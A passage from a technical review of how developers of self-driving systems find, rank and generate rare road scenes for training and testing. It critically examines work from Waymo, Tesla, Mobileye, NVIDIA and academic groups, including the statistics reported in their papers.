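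Breitenstein and colleagues also simulated a dangerous mistake by relabelling part of a person as road. The altered image had an ordinary mIoU of 60.67%, close to the average of 61.47% for single images, so the ordinary score did not reveal the mistake. The weighted score was 56.03%, but they don't give its value before the change, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the relabelled person.

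Two of the criteria measure danger less well than they seem to. The time to collision assumes a constant 50 km/h, so it only measures distance, and a cyclist riding away counts as much as one coming closer. The second criterion penalizes a network less for labelling a person as road with high confidence than for doing so with low confidence. The score also needs the correct labels, so developers can use it to evaluate a model or search labelled data, but not to rank an unlabelled pool.

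### Uncertainty, rarity or harm

The five criteria mix the three things a developer could rank scenes by: the model's uncertainty, the scene's rarity and the possible harm. In *Mining the Long Tail*, Guillen-Perez (2025) compared similar signals one at a time by training motion planners on more than 100,000 recorded Waymo scenarios. Each signal determined how often a moment appeared in training. The table shows how often each planner collided in 1,000 other scenarios, replayed in a simulator.

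| What raised a moment's weight | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (two baselines) | 16.0% and 14.0% |
| Danger, by hand-written rules | 8.0% |
| Rarity of the human driver's action | 6.5% |
| Disagreement among five small models | 5.5% |

All three signals helped a great deal. Rarity and disagreement differed by ten scenarios, which could be due to chance. The danger rules came last, but they gave weight to crowded scenes and distance from the centre of the lane, which are only loosely related to harm, so the result is stronger evidence against these rules than against ranking by harm in general. The results are for a planner that received the positions of other road users as input, so a perception model might benefit from a different signal.

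The rarity signal resembles the A-Eye rig more than its name suggests, because it measures what the driver did, while Waymo's density score measures what the object looks like. Hard braking is rare, and people mostly do it because they have seen a danger.

Lu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *ActiveAD*, use recorded driving in a similar way to choose which clips people should label. Their selection score for a driving model that plans its own route is

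L = L_DE + α L_SC + β L_AU,

where α and β set the balance between the parts. L_DE is the average distance between the planned route and the one that the human driver took. L_SC, the "soft collision" term, adds up exp(−d) over time, where d is the predicted distance to the nearest road user. A gap of one metre contributes 0.37 and a gap of five metres 0.007. A simple count of predicted collisions would have been almost useless, since good models collide in under 1% of cases. L_AU measures uncertainty about what nearby road users will do next.

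If the model fails to detect a pedestrian, neither the soft collision term nor the uncertainty term reflects the danger. The first term may still reveal it, because the human driver will have braked or swerved where the model planned to drive on. With 30% of the clips in nuScenes labelled, the model planned about as well as leading models trained on all of them.

Estimates of harm can also guide training after people have labelled the data. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, rate each pedestrian's risk κ from 0 to 1, based on distance and on the earliest moment at which pedestrian and car could meet. The penalty for a detection with confidence p is then

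−α (1 − p)^(2 − κ) log p,

where α is a constant. Training two detectors this way reduced misses of pedestrians at risk without making detection worse elsewhere. The formula helps least where the need is greatest, however. For a pedestrian at the highest risk, the penalty doubles if p is 0.5 but rises by only 11% if p is 0.1, when the detector has almost missed the person.

All of these methods depend on someone's definition of harm. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that there is no standard way to label critical situations. Nearly everything in its simulated accident data counted as critical under two established danger metrics, which makes them useless for ranking.

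A developer can also measure failures directly. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a loop that maps how often a driving model fails under different conditions and uses that map to guide further training. In scenes where pedestrians step out from behind an obstacle, the share of collision-free runs rose from 39.0% to 76.5% for one model and from 26.1% to 57.9% for another. Needless braking in matching control scenes stayed at or below 1.3%, so the models had not simply learnt to brake everywhere. This approach only covers dangers that someone has thought to simulate, whereas a safety driver can also react to dangers nobody anticipated.

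### Takeovers as training data

Later researchers have used takeovers to train models that drive the car. In *CoReVLA*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2025) used a setup close to A-Eye's. When their model crashed or got stuck in a simulator, they replayed the scene for a safety driver in a virtual-reality headset, who took over when it became dangerous. They then trained the model to choose the driver's action over its own. Its success rate rose from 20% to 50%, but the test set had only ten routes.

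To collect more takeovers, *TakeAD* (2025) replaces the person with a rule-based program that has perfect information about the simulated scene. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also used such a program, which took over if, for example, a collision was less than a second away at current speeds. Training on this data alone raised the success rate from 64.8% to 68.5% on 220 routes. Results were best when takeover data made up 20% of the training samples and worst when it made up all of them. In the A-Eye experiment, corner cases made up 29%.

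Human takeovers on real roads are messier. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 of them from production cars in three Chinese cities. Navigation problems accounted for 36% of the raw recordings and obstacle avoidance for 22%, so drivers often take over because the car is about to miss a turn, not because anyone is in danger. Drivers also intervened needlessly or too late.

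Late reactions matter less in the A-Eye rig, because the safety driver only picks the scene and the simulator provides the labels. In the production cars, the model imitates the driver's reaction, so it can learn to brake late. Ren and colleagues therefore created versions of each correction that began 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, along with variations of the model's own plans. A second network, trained partly on the takeovers, scored these alternatives. They replaced the recorded route with the best alternative if it scored clearly higher, which happened for about a third of the moments in the six seconds before a takeover.

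They tested the models on 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. The original model passed 70.9% of them, a model that imitated the drivers directly passed 75.3%, and one trained on the corrected routes passed 81.6%. In scenes where another car cut in, direct imitation lowered the pass rate from 86.9% to 84.9%, while training on the corrected routes raised it to 92.7%.

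## Waymo's end-to-end dataset: searching 6.4 million miles of driving logs

For *WOD-E2E*, published in October 2025, Waymo researchers searched recordings of driverless and manual driving for rare scenes and released 4,021 of them. They built the dataset for end-to-end models, which turn camera images directly into a planned route. Nearly all recordings from driverless cars show ordinary driving, and there is no driver whose takeovers would mark the scenes worth keeping.

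### Rules, a language model and human reviewers

Software automatically labels every recording with the objects around the car, their movement from frame to frame, their likely next moves and the layout of the road. The researchers wrote rules that use these labels to search for scenes, and sorted the scenes into 11 groups. The groups are construction zones, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, cut-ins, debris and other foreign objects, special vehicles, manoeuvres on multi-lane roads, manoeuvres on single-lane roads, "Spotlight" and "Others".

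Two of the rules are:

- *Cut-ins:* a road user in a neighbouring lane cuts aggressively across the car's own lane.
- *Single-lane manoeuvres:* the car has to deal with a vehicle whose door is open on a narrow single-lane road.

A program could check the first rule from tracks and a map, for example by looking for vehicles that cross the lane line less than ten metres ahead. The second rule also needs a labeller that recognises open doors. The paper gives no thresholds for its rules, so nobody outside Waymo can repeat the search or tell how aggressive a cut-in had to be.

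For the Spotlight group, the researchers used Gemini, a Google language model that also handles images, to search for scenes with particular rare objects. Elsewhere they describe these scenes as manually selected, so people probably chose among Gemini's results. The "Others" group has no selection rule. Finally, human reviewers removed the selected scenes that weren't rare.

### What the search finds and what it misses

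The researchers tested the search on a recent set of logs.

| Stage | Miles | Share of all miles |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | 6,391,012 | 100% |
| Selected automatically | 6,888 | 0.11% |
| Kept by reviewers (30%) | about 2,070 | 0.03% |

At an average speed of 25 mph, the full logs would take about 256,000 hours to watch, and the selected miles about 276 hours. Reviewers rejected a far smaller share than in CODA, where only about one in a hundred filtered scenes contained a corner case. The dataset is evidently not just the output of this test, because 2,070 miles at the same speed would make about 15,000 segments of 20 seconds.

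The 30% is the precision of the automatic search. Its recall is unknown because nobody reviewed the 6.38 million miles it discarded. The 0.03% therefore includes only driving that matched a rule and was accepted by a reviewer, and the true share of rare driving may be much higher.

The search misses some scenes because nobody wrote a rule for them. The rules for cyclists cover riders who lose control and riders in groups, but not a lone rider with a ladder across the handlebars. It misses other scenes because the automatic labeller mislabels the objects in them. If a dog is labelled as a plastic bag, the rule about animals on the road doesn't apply. This is a serious gap for a safety dataset, since the car may well misidentify the same objects. A labeller that runs after the drive can use later frames, which helps with a dog that the car recognised too late, but not with an object that looks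 unfamiliar in every frame.

Searching with Gemini may recover some of these scenes, but someone still has to think of the object first. The density and disagreement scores in earlier sections don't require that, so a developer could use them alongside the rules.

Measuring recall would take a lot of work. Reviewers would need about 400 hours to watch 10,000 randomly chosen miles from the discarded logs, assuming a driving speed of 25 mph. Even if they found nothing rare, up to about 0.03% of the discarded miles could still be rare (at 95% confidence, if rare miles occur independently). That would be about 1,900 miles, nearly as many as the search found.

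### What the dataset contains

The paper gives the dataset's length as about 12 hours, but 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each add up to 22.3 hours. The 2,037 training segments alone come to 11.3 hours, and the rest are 479 validation segments and 1,505 test segments. Waymo withholds the last eight seconds of each test segment, which leaves about 19 hours of published video.

Each segment has video from eight cameras that cover all directions, the car's recent positions and speed, and an instruction to go straight, left or right. The largest categories are intersections, foreign objects and pedestrians. In most segments the car keeps going straight, sometimes while braking hard or swerving. Turns at intersections make up about 30% and lane changes 10.3%. Some cities appear only in the test set, so the test also measures how well a model performs in unfamiliar places.

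The labels rate driving instead of marking objects, so a developer can't train an object detector on them directly. In each segment, labellers looked for the first moment when the critical event was visible. An existing model generated up to 64 possible routes for the next five seconds, and software narrowed these down, usually to fewer than 12. The labellers picked three different routes, at least one of them good, and rated each from 0 to 10. They took off two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficient driving.

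A model's planned route gets a score according to how closely it follows one of the rated routes. For a route with rating s, the score at a given moment is

s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0), with m = max(Δ_lng / τ_lng, Δ_lat / τ_lat),

where Δ_lng and Δ_lat are the distances between the two routes along and across the direction of travel, and τ_lng and τ_lat are the tolerances. At 11 metres per second or more, the tolerances are 4 metres along and 1 metre across after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five seconds. They shrink to half at very low speeds.

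Suppose a planned route differs from a route rated 10 only sideways, by 1.2 metres after three seconds and 1.5 metres after five. It scores 6.3 at three seconds and 10 at five, for an average of 8.2. The metric uses the best-matching rated route, and the score never goes below 4. A route that runs into debris can therefore score the same 4 as a harmless route that the labellers didn't rate.

In the paper's test of the metric, fine-tuning a Gemini-based model on the training segments raised its score from 7.14 to 7.22 on an internal test set of similar scenes. Using all the cameras raised it to 7.30, and generating several answers per scene raised it to 7.39. The researchers wanted to check that better-equipped models get better scores, so they didn't compare the mined segments with the same amount of ordinary driving. It's therefore unclear how much the search for rare scenes contributed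 to the 0.08-point gain from fine-tuning.

### Letting Gemini judge rarity

To compare WOD-E2E with other popular driving datasets, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the front-camera images from each test set. The prompt described four tiers of rarity, based on complexity, risk and unusual factors, and asked for a score from 0 to 100 with reasons. They then ranked the scenes in each dataset by score and plotted the average for the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. The top 10% of WOD-E2E averaged around 93, and its average was higher than those of the other datasets at every cutoff.

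WOD-E2E probably contains more rare scenes, since its makers selected for them, but the scores are weak evidence of how rare those scenes are. Gemini didn't have the driving logs, so it couldn't count how often anything happens and could only rate how unusual a scene looked. A model trained on internet pictures may rate a dog as ordinary even though dogs seldom appear in driving recordings. The prompt also mixes rarity with risk and complexity, so a crowded junction might score highly even though the car meets one every day.

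Gemini also helped to choose some of the scenes. If it tends to rate certain things as unusual, scenes containing them are more likely both to enter the dataset and to score high. NVIDIA's combined test set had a similar bias. The front camera may also miss what makes a scene unusual if it is beside or behind the car. The researchers did not compare Gemini's scores with human ratings or with counts from the logs, although Waymo has the logs needed for the counts.

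### Tesla's trigger classifiers

WOD-E2E came from a search of stored logs. A company with a large fleet on the road can also ask its cars for more examples, but they record too much to upload everything. Tesla has patented a way for the car itself to choose what to send. Karpathy (2025), in *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, the European patent, describes the following steps, using a tyre on the road as an example:

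1. *Train a trigger classifier.* People collect perhaps 100 to 1,000 images of tyres on roads, along with images that contain none. They run these through the network that the cars already use and train a small classifier on the output of one of its intermediate layers.
2. *Send it to the cars.* This happens wirelessly and leaves the driving software unchanged, so the cars can start collecting within minutes.
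3. *Score each image.* The classifier can be as simple as w · x + b, where x is the intermediate output, w a list of weights and b a constant. A score near 1 means that the image probably shows a tyre, and a score near −1 that it probably doesn't.
4. *Upload.* The car sends the image if the score exceeds a threshold such as 0.5 and other conditions hold, for instance that it has sent nothing in the past 30 minutes.
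5. *Retrain.* People or a more accurate model remove the false alarms. Developers label the rest, retrain the driving network and send it to the cars.

The classifier adds little computation because the car has already calculated x. An intermediate layer also holds more information than the final one, which keeps only what is needed for the network's current task. In one of the patent's examples, the second-to-last layer has 64 numbers and the last has 32.

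Even a good classifier will raise many false alarms when the target is rare. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a tyre, and the classifier flags 90% of the images with tyres and 0.1% of those without. Out of a million images, it would flag 90 with tyres and about 1,000 without. Reviewers would discard more than nine in ten of the flagged images, but they would have to check only about 1,100 images instead of a million.

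The patent also has a partial remedy for missed tyres. If several cars report a tyre at the same place, the server can instruct other cars nearby to upload their images regardless of their classifiers' scores. These images may show the tyre half hidden or from an odd angle, views that a classifier trained on a few hundred examples would probably miss.

Tesla received the US patent, number 12,792,972, on November 10, 2026, after an application in September 2019. Under its first claim, as reproduced in Nebula's *Tesla patents system to pick which car sensor data*, the trigger classifier runs only after the intermediate output has indicated that the driving network "cannot make a predetermined classification". Depending on how Tesla implements this, a network that confidently mistakes the tyre for a shadow might never start the classifier. Selection by uncertainty has the same weakness.

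A patent shows what a company wants to protect, which may differ from what its cars do, but there are signs that Tesla does something similar to what the patent describes. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* mentions "Fleet Learning video clips" of several megabytes. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, an article about a 2020 talk by Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, reports that his team trained the company's driving software to detect stop signs partly hidden by leaves. The patent reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how many useful images the method finds or how much they improve the network.

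### Mobileye's mathematics of the long tail

In Tesla's method, a person has to decide that tyres are a problem. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, wants software to do this instead. To explain why, it first calculates how slowly a model learns rare scenes from ordinary data.

In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) consider a scene that makes up a share p of the training data. After T training steps, the model has trained on it about pT times. Each time, the model's weights move in the right direction, so the useful signal grows with pT.

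Common scenes add noise. At a junction, a driver may safely wait or go, but the recording contains only one of these choices. Training then moves the weights a little towards whatever that driver happened to do. These movements cancel out on average, but they leave a random remainder that grows with √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions of the input. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore about

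pT / √(T/d) = p √(Td).

The model learns the rare scene once this ratio reaches about 1, which takes T ≈ 1/(d p²) steps. A scene ten times rarer therefore takes a hundred times as many training steps.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then work out what this means for the model's overall error. They rank rare scenes by frequency and assume that the frequency of the scene at rank i is proportional to i^(−β), where a β closer to 1 means a heavier tail. If the model has learnt every scene down to rank i, its remaining error ε is the combined frequency of all the rarer ones, which is proportional to i^(1−β). Putting the two results together gives

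T ∝ 1 / (d ε^(2β/(β−1))).

Halving the error takes 16 times as much data for β = 2, where the exponent is 4, and 1,024 times as much for β = 1.25, where the exponent is 10. In the second case, reducing the error a hundredfold would take 10²⁰ times as much data, which no fleet could collect.

These figures depend heavily on β, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't estimate it for driving. A value of 1.25 gives the slow improvement they cite for language models. Their mathematical model also labels 90% of the examples by coin toss. That may be a fair simplification of copying human drivers, who often have several safe options, but it is usually clear whether a picture contains a pedestrian. Without this noise, the training data would only need to include each scene often enough, and T would grow roughly with 1/p instead of 1/p². The calculation is therefore a stronger argument about end-to-end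 driving than about perception.

The calculation does give a reason to train on a higher share of rare scenes. If a developer raises a scene's share from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the number of steps in the formula falls to a ten-thousandth. But the model represents each rare scene as a single fixed input, so copying one example would work as well as finding new ones. Real tyres differ in shape, position and lighting, and the calculation can't show how many different examples a detector needs.

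### Meteor: software that names the failure

*Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) introduces Mobileye's answer, an AI agent called Meteor. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all data, so a disastrous but very rare failure hardly counts. Training against the single worst example would give such failures more weight, but one wrong label could take over the training. The proposed objective instead looks for the worst kind of scene:

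min_θ max_s E_{(x,y)∼G(s)} [ℓ(f_θ(x), y)].

Here s is a kind of scene described in words, such as a fallen motorcyclist facing traffic, and G(s) supplies variations of it. E is the average over these variations, f_θ is the model with weights θ, and ℓ is its error on input x with correct answer y. Suppose one mislabelled image has an error of 10 and 99 similar images have an error of 0.01 each. Their average error is only 0.11, so this scene correctly ranks far below one in which the model has an error of 5 on every variation.

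In 2022, Mobileye had already described a search tool that used natural language to find rare scenes in some 200 petabytes of driving data. Meteor writes its own searches:

1. A vision-language model describes every clip in about 120 words and rates its visibility, rarity and complexity. This makes millions of hours of driving searchable.
2. Meteor examines a failure of the current model on the training data and proposes a cause. In one example, the model seems to need a visible head, torso and legs to recognise a person.
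3. It turns the proposed cause into searches such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood".
4. It runs the current model on the results. If the error is clearly worse than average, Meteor accepts the explanation and passes the scenes on for training.

If the recordings contain too few examples, a tool called Genario generates more.

Unlike the rules behind WOD-E2E, these searches don't have to be written in advance, so Meteor could find a weakness that no engineer had suspected. It still needs a first failure, which can only be detected by comparing the model's output with a correct label. If the labels also leave out the person behind the car bonnet, missing that person doesn't count as an error. Meteor must also be able to describe the failure in words.

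The test in step 4 also has a weakness, because it checks whether a failure is repeatable, and more data may not fix a repeatable failure. Pedestrians a few pixels high in fog would have a worse error than average in search after search, much like the collective outliers that Karamcheti and colleagues found. The objective also doesn't account for how likely or harmful a scene is. Mobileye lists aircraft on the road among Meteor's finds, and a model that is very poor at recognising them could get more training on them than on fallen motorcyclists.

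Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes Meteor and Genario as a way to "rapidly improve performance where it matters most". Neither this announcement nor the technical post gives error rates before and after training, or a comparison with the same number of randomly chosen scenes.

### Waymo's Critic

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company finds training cases in its own fleet's driving. A model called the Critic reviews recordings of driverless trips and flags driving that could have been better. Waymo then generates better alternatives for those moments and trains the driving model on them. The Critic checks in simulation whether the retrained model still has the problem, and Waymo puts the model on the road only after a safety review.

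The Critic flags unsafe or illegal driving, as well as rough turns and uncomfortable braking. Large versions of it are too slow to review the whole fleet's driving, so Waymo uses them to train smaller ones. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) puts the workload at millions of road miles a week, plus tens of billions in simulation. It also mentions feedback from riders and local communities as a way to find problems to fix.

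Searching by behaviour can find cases that a list of objects would miss. If the car brakes sharply for a shadow, the Critic can flag the braking even if nobody wrote a rule about shadows. The method is weaker when the car fails to detect a danger and drives on smoothly.

Waymo writes that without a good Critic, the driving model risks "grading its own homework". Yet the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all come from the same foundation model, according to its 2025 post. If that model can't recognise a thin cable across the road, the car may not brake, the Critic may not flag the mistake and the simulator may leave the cable out. Rider complaints are more independent, but they depend on someone noticing the problem. Waymo doesn't say in either post how many known failures the Critic detects, or how often it raises a false alarm.

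Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the standards Waymo promotes also favour a company with years of driving data. Waymo reports a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, but that figure reflects its sensors, maps and driving software as well as its choice of training data. Its recalls, including the one over school buses, show more directly how it fixes a particular failure.

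Published results for comparable loops come from other groups. Ren and colleagues achieved gains with corrected takeovers, which makes it plausible that the company loops work too. But the researchers started from moments when a human driver had stepped in, and did not test whether software can find such moments by itself, which is what Meteor and the Critic are supposed to do.

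## OpenLongTail: generating rare scenes instead of finding them

Waymo and Mobileye search recordings from cars with a full set of cameras. Many other rare events exist only as dashcam videos, which show the road ahead but not the sides, so a driving model that expects several cameras can't train on them. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system released in July, generates the missing views. The rare event still comes from a real video that someone has to find.

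### From one camera to six

The input is a front-camera video of 41 frames, a text prompt and the layout of the cameras that the system should imitate. The system then works in four steps:

1. *Recover the car's path.* A network estimates the camera's position in each frame, in metres. These estimates jitter, so one filter smooths them forwards through the clip and another backwards.
2. *Move known pixels into the other views.* A second network estimates how far away each point in the front view is, which lets the system calculate where that point would appear in another camera. The side cameras overlap with the front one. The rear cameras don't, so the system uses earlier frames for them, because a van that was ahead a moment ago may now be behind.
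3. *Describe the lines of sight.* For each small patch of each view, the system calculates six numbers, r = (d, o × d), where o is the camera's position and d the direction in which the patch lies. Two cameras that look along the same line get the same six numbers wherever they stand on it, which helps the generator to draw the same thing in both.
4. *Generate the views in order.* A diffusion model fills in the two side views, then two rear corners and finally a narrow rear view. Each view takes account of neighbours that are already finished.

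Liu and colleagues adapted an open video generator for this by training it on about 200,000 driving clips, which took four days on 32 GPUs. They then compared its output with real camera views for 218 clips from new scenes. Matching software paired points between the generated views, and 82% of those points fitted the camera geometry, compared with 19% for the best competing method.

The generated views match each other much better than they match the real images. Their similarity to the real images corresponds to a typical pixel error of 22% to 26% of the full brightness range. Some of this error is unavoidable because the front camera never recorded most of what was beside and behind the car. But if the generator draws a cyclist who wasn't there, a model trained to copy the recorded driver could learn to ignore such cyclists.

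### Fine-tuning Alpamayo R1

Alpamayo R1, an NVIDIA driving model with ten billion parameters, takes four views: the front, a zoomed-in crop of the front, and one on each side. So only the two side views are synthetic in this experiment. Liu and colleagues first trained the model's vision-language part to predict the route as a series of tokens. They then froze that part and trained a second part to output the route itself.

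Every fine-tuned version trained on 10,000 random driving trajectories. Some also trained on rare clips from NVIDIA's recordings or from WOD-E2E, with either real or generated side views. The models then drove in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes in 3D and renders new images as the car moves. The test is closed-loop because a model's actions determine what its cameras show next. Each cell gives the driving score (higher is better) and the collision rate.

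| Training data | Complex intersections | Cyclists | Uncommon vehicles | Work zones | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.457, 71.4% | 0.534, 50.0% | 0.575, 50.0% | 0.683, 50.0% | 0.534, 58.8% |
| Random | 0.659, 25.0% | 0.670, 0% | 0.733, 0% | 0.936, 0% | 0.716, 11.1% |
| Random + real rare | 0.743, 0% | 0.688, 0% | 0.758, 0% | 0.938, 0% | 0.764, 0% |
| Random + synthetic rare | 0.747, 0% | 0.662, 0% | 0.717, 0% | 0.935, 0% | 0.748, 0% |
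| Random + real rare, with Waymo | 0.691, 12.5% | 0.691, 0% | 0.735, 0% | 0.958, 0% | 0.736, 5.6% |
| Random + synthetic rare, with Waymo | 0.699, 12.5% | 0.689, 0% | 0.765, 0% | 0.950, 0% | 0.748, 5.6% |
| *Apparent number of cases* | 8 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 18 |

Liu and colleagues report testing 53 events with two runs each, but the percentages and averages don't fit that number. They fit 18 cases, split as in the last row (and 17 for the model without fine-tuning). For example, the 11.1% would be two collisions in 18 cases.

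OpenLongTail highlights a rise in score from 0.534 to 0.748 with synthetic data. Random driving data alone raised the score to 0.716, which accounts for 85% of that gain. Adding real rare clips to the random data raised the score by a further 0.048, while adding synthetic clips instead raised it by 0.032. The synthetic clips worked slightly better than the real ones at intersections, equally well in work zones, and less well for cyclists and uncommon vehicles. Outside intersections, the model trained with synthetic clips scored no better than the one trained on random data alone.

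With so few cases, most of these differences could be noise. If the models with and without synthetic rare clips were equally safe, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that both collisions involved the model without them. No collisions in 18 cases is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 15%. The only clear benefit is from fine-tuning itself, which reduced collisions from 10 in 17 cases to 2 in 18. The study also has no run that adds more random trajectories instead of rare clips, so part of the small extra gain may come from having more data.

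Adding Waymo's clips left the average for synthetic data unchanged and brought back one collision at an intersection. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the sources. NVIDIA's rare clips include 671 in which cones, closures or faint markings leave the normal lanes unclear, and 62 in which a person directs traffic. Waymo's include 52 of the first kind and none of the second. The intersection score fell just as much when the Waymo clips kept their real side views, so the generator was probably not at fault, and the choice of source videos still matters when software generates the other views.

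### When the generator lacks examples too

OpenLongTail starts with a real picture of the rare object. A generator that has to draw the object itself has the same shortage of examples as the detector. Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *M4World* that a rare object often appears in fewer than five of their clips. General training on driving data doesn't guarantee that the generator can draw such an object on request.

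M4World generates video for all the cameras around a car, with matching lidar scans. A developer specifies the road layout and weather, and gives each object a 3D box, a class, a description and a reference picture. Cheng and colleagues fine-tune the generator separately for each rare object. Half of the training clips show the object and half show ordinary driving, so the generator keeps its general abilities. They train only a small set of added weights, which takes a few hundred steps.

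OpenLongTail's test case is a truck hauling large trees, whose branches hide almost the whole vehicle from behind. Hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings contained fewer than five clips of such a truck. Cheng and colleagues generated 500 ten-second clips and added them to 50,000 real ones to train a detector. With the generated clips, the detector found 69 of 99 labelled boxes, up from 1 without them. Mean AP on ordinary test data barely changed (66.7% without the generated clips, 66.8% with them).

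The gain is large, but all 99 boxes could come from one truck filmed for ten seconds at ten frames a second. Cheng and colleagues don't say whether the generator had trained on the same clips. If it had, the detector may have learnt to recognise those particular trucks. They also didn't try repeating the few real clips during training, which might have helped too, as it did in NVIDIA's offline study.

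M4World also has a variant that needs no fine-tuning for each object. A developer edits the object into the first frame, and the generator carries it through the rest of the video. Cheng and colleagues show examples of this but do not report how it affects a detector.

### How close generated images come to real ones

In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between synthetic and real data for ordinary cars, buses and trucks. They rebuilt recorded drives inside a detailed 3D copy of two South Korean city districts, then used a diffusion model to make the simulator's images realistic. Since all versions show the same scenes, differences in a detector's accuracy come mainly from how the images look.

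| Training images | Mean AP on real images |
|---|---|
| Simulator | 6.9 |
| Generated from the simulator | 33.9 |
| Half generated, half real | 36.1 |
| Real | 37.6 |
| Real, plus a generated copy of each | 38.6 |

The raw simulator images were almost useless for this detector on real roads. This calls for caution about the A-Eye results, since Kowol and colleagues both trained and tested in a simulator. Generated images closed most of the gap, but the generator had trained on real images of the same scenes.

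Results were worse for new scenes. When Lim and colleagues simulated other drives in the same districts, two more detectors trained only on the generated images achieved 60% and 62% of the accuracy they reached with real images. Adding the generated copies of recorded scenes to the training data raised these figures to 93% and 89%. The gap may well be wider for rare objects, because a generator has fewer examples of them to learn from.

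NVIDIA used its own generator, Cosmos-Drive-Dreams, in a more targeted way. It reports that adding a small number of synthetic clips aimed at particular corner cases, such as those with vulnerable road users, can improve route prediction in those cases without making driving worse overall.

### Letting failures decide what to generate

Generation can also form part of an active learning loop. Park, Surana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model*, apply this to models that predict where other road users will go. Their method, GALTraj, works as follows:

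1. Train the prediction model for two thirds of the usual time.
2. Mark every training scene in which the error for at least one road user exceeds a threshold.
3. Generate new versions of these scenes with a traffic simulator based on diffusion.
4. Add them to the training set, train further and repeat from step 2.

In step 3, the simulator has to vary the scene without losing what made it difficult. Diffusion normally starts from pure noise, which tends to produce common behaviour. GALTraj instead starts from the recorded path plus an amount of noise that depends on the road user. If the model failed to predict a car's U-turn, that car starts only a quarter of the way towards pure noise, which preserves the U-turn. Road users who interact closely with it start 60% of the way. Everyone else starts from pure noise, with extra guidance that keeps them on the road and prevents collisions.

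The table shows errors in metres on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset for the best of six predicted paths. The middle column gives the average error along the path for the hardest 1% of cases, and the last column gives the error at the end of the path for all cases.

| Training method | Hardest 1% | All cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.81 | 0.654 |
| Repeating hard scenes | 4.30 | 0.668 |
| Generating without these controls | 4.56 | 0.612 |
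| GALTraj | 3.43 | 0.558 |

On the hardest cases, repeating the recorded scenes worked better than uncontrolled generation. Park and colleagues found the same ranking on a second dataset and with a second prediction model, where uncontrolled generation lowered the error only from 7.71 to 7.70. A developer who generates data should therefore compare it with repetition, which requires almost no extra computation, whereas GALTraj lengthened each pass through the training data by up to 36%.

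The loop needs no annotators because the recording shows where each road user went. Unlabelled images provide no correct answers to check an object detector against, so a developer would have to use a selection score or pay for labels first. Selecting by error didn't help with large vehicles in Waymo's rare-object search. It may work better here because the prediction model is given each road user's position and doesn't have to recognise road users from a few lidar points.

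### Changing one object and checking the decision

Generated scenes can also test a model. For *CoLT-Drive*, a benchmark from September, Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to insert 50 kinds of object into 29 driving scenes and left the rest of each picture unchanged. The model must choose one action for speed and one for steering, such as "slow down" and "nudge left". Three people decided which combinations were acceptable, and they agreed completely on 78.5% of the pictures before discussing the rest.

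Some objects look alike but require different actions. A car must slow down and steer around a pothole, but it can drive over a dark stain. Each picture also has a version without the other vehicles, to check whether the model reacts to the object or to the traffic. The table gives the percentage of acceptable decisions with the traffic left in.

| Model | People and animals | Full blockages | Road hazards | Rigid objects | Harmless objects |
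|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.7 | 81.0 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 91.5 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 99.7 | 66.6 | 27.6 | 13.8 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 36.2 | 38.3 | 35.6 | 30.0 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, fine-tuned on ordinary driving | 29.3 | 16.9 | 10.9 | 11.2 | 88.3 |

Alpamayo 1.5 almost always responded acceptably to people and animals. It did poorly with rigid objects such as a fallen ladder, which usually require the car to steer around them as well as slow down. Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-2B, a small general model, on ordinary driving raised its accuracy on ordinary scenes from 12.4% to 58.3% but lowered its accuracy on the whole benchmark from 50.3% to 32.4%.

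Tang and colleagues reached 60.8% with the same small model by blending the fine-tuned weights with the original ones and training small add-on modules. But 84.7% of the resulting model's answers were to slow down, and it did worse on rigid objects than the original model (22.2%). Each picture is scored separately, so a model that usually slows down gets credit wherever slowing down is acceptable. Scoring a pothole and its matching stain as one item, correct only if both decisions are correct, would test more directly whether the object changed the decision.

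On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the realism of the pictures with inserted objects at 4.31, close to the 4.58 they gave real corner cases. The ranking of 13 models on 75 real photographs closely matched their ranking on similar generated ones (a correlation of 0.93), which supports using generated pictures to compare models. However, the generated pictures are single images from only 29 places, and Tang and colleagues warn against reading the models' scores as evidence of safe driving.

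### Selecting or generating

| | Selecting from recordings | Generating |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Rises with rarity, and people label every example | High for each new kind of object, then low per clip |
| Label accuracy | Annotators make mistakes | The label is free, but the picture may not match it |
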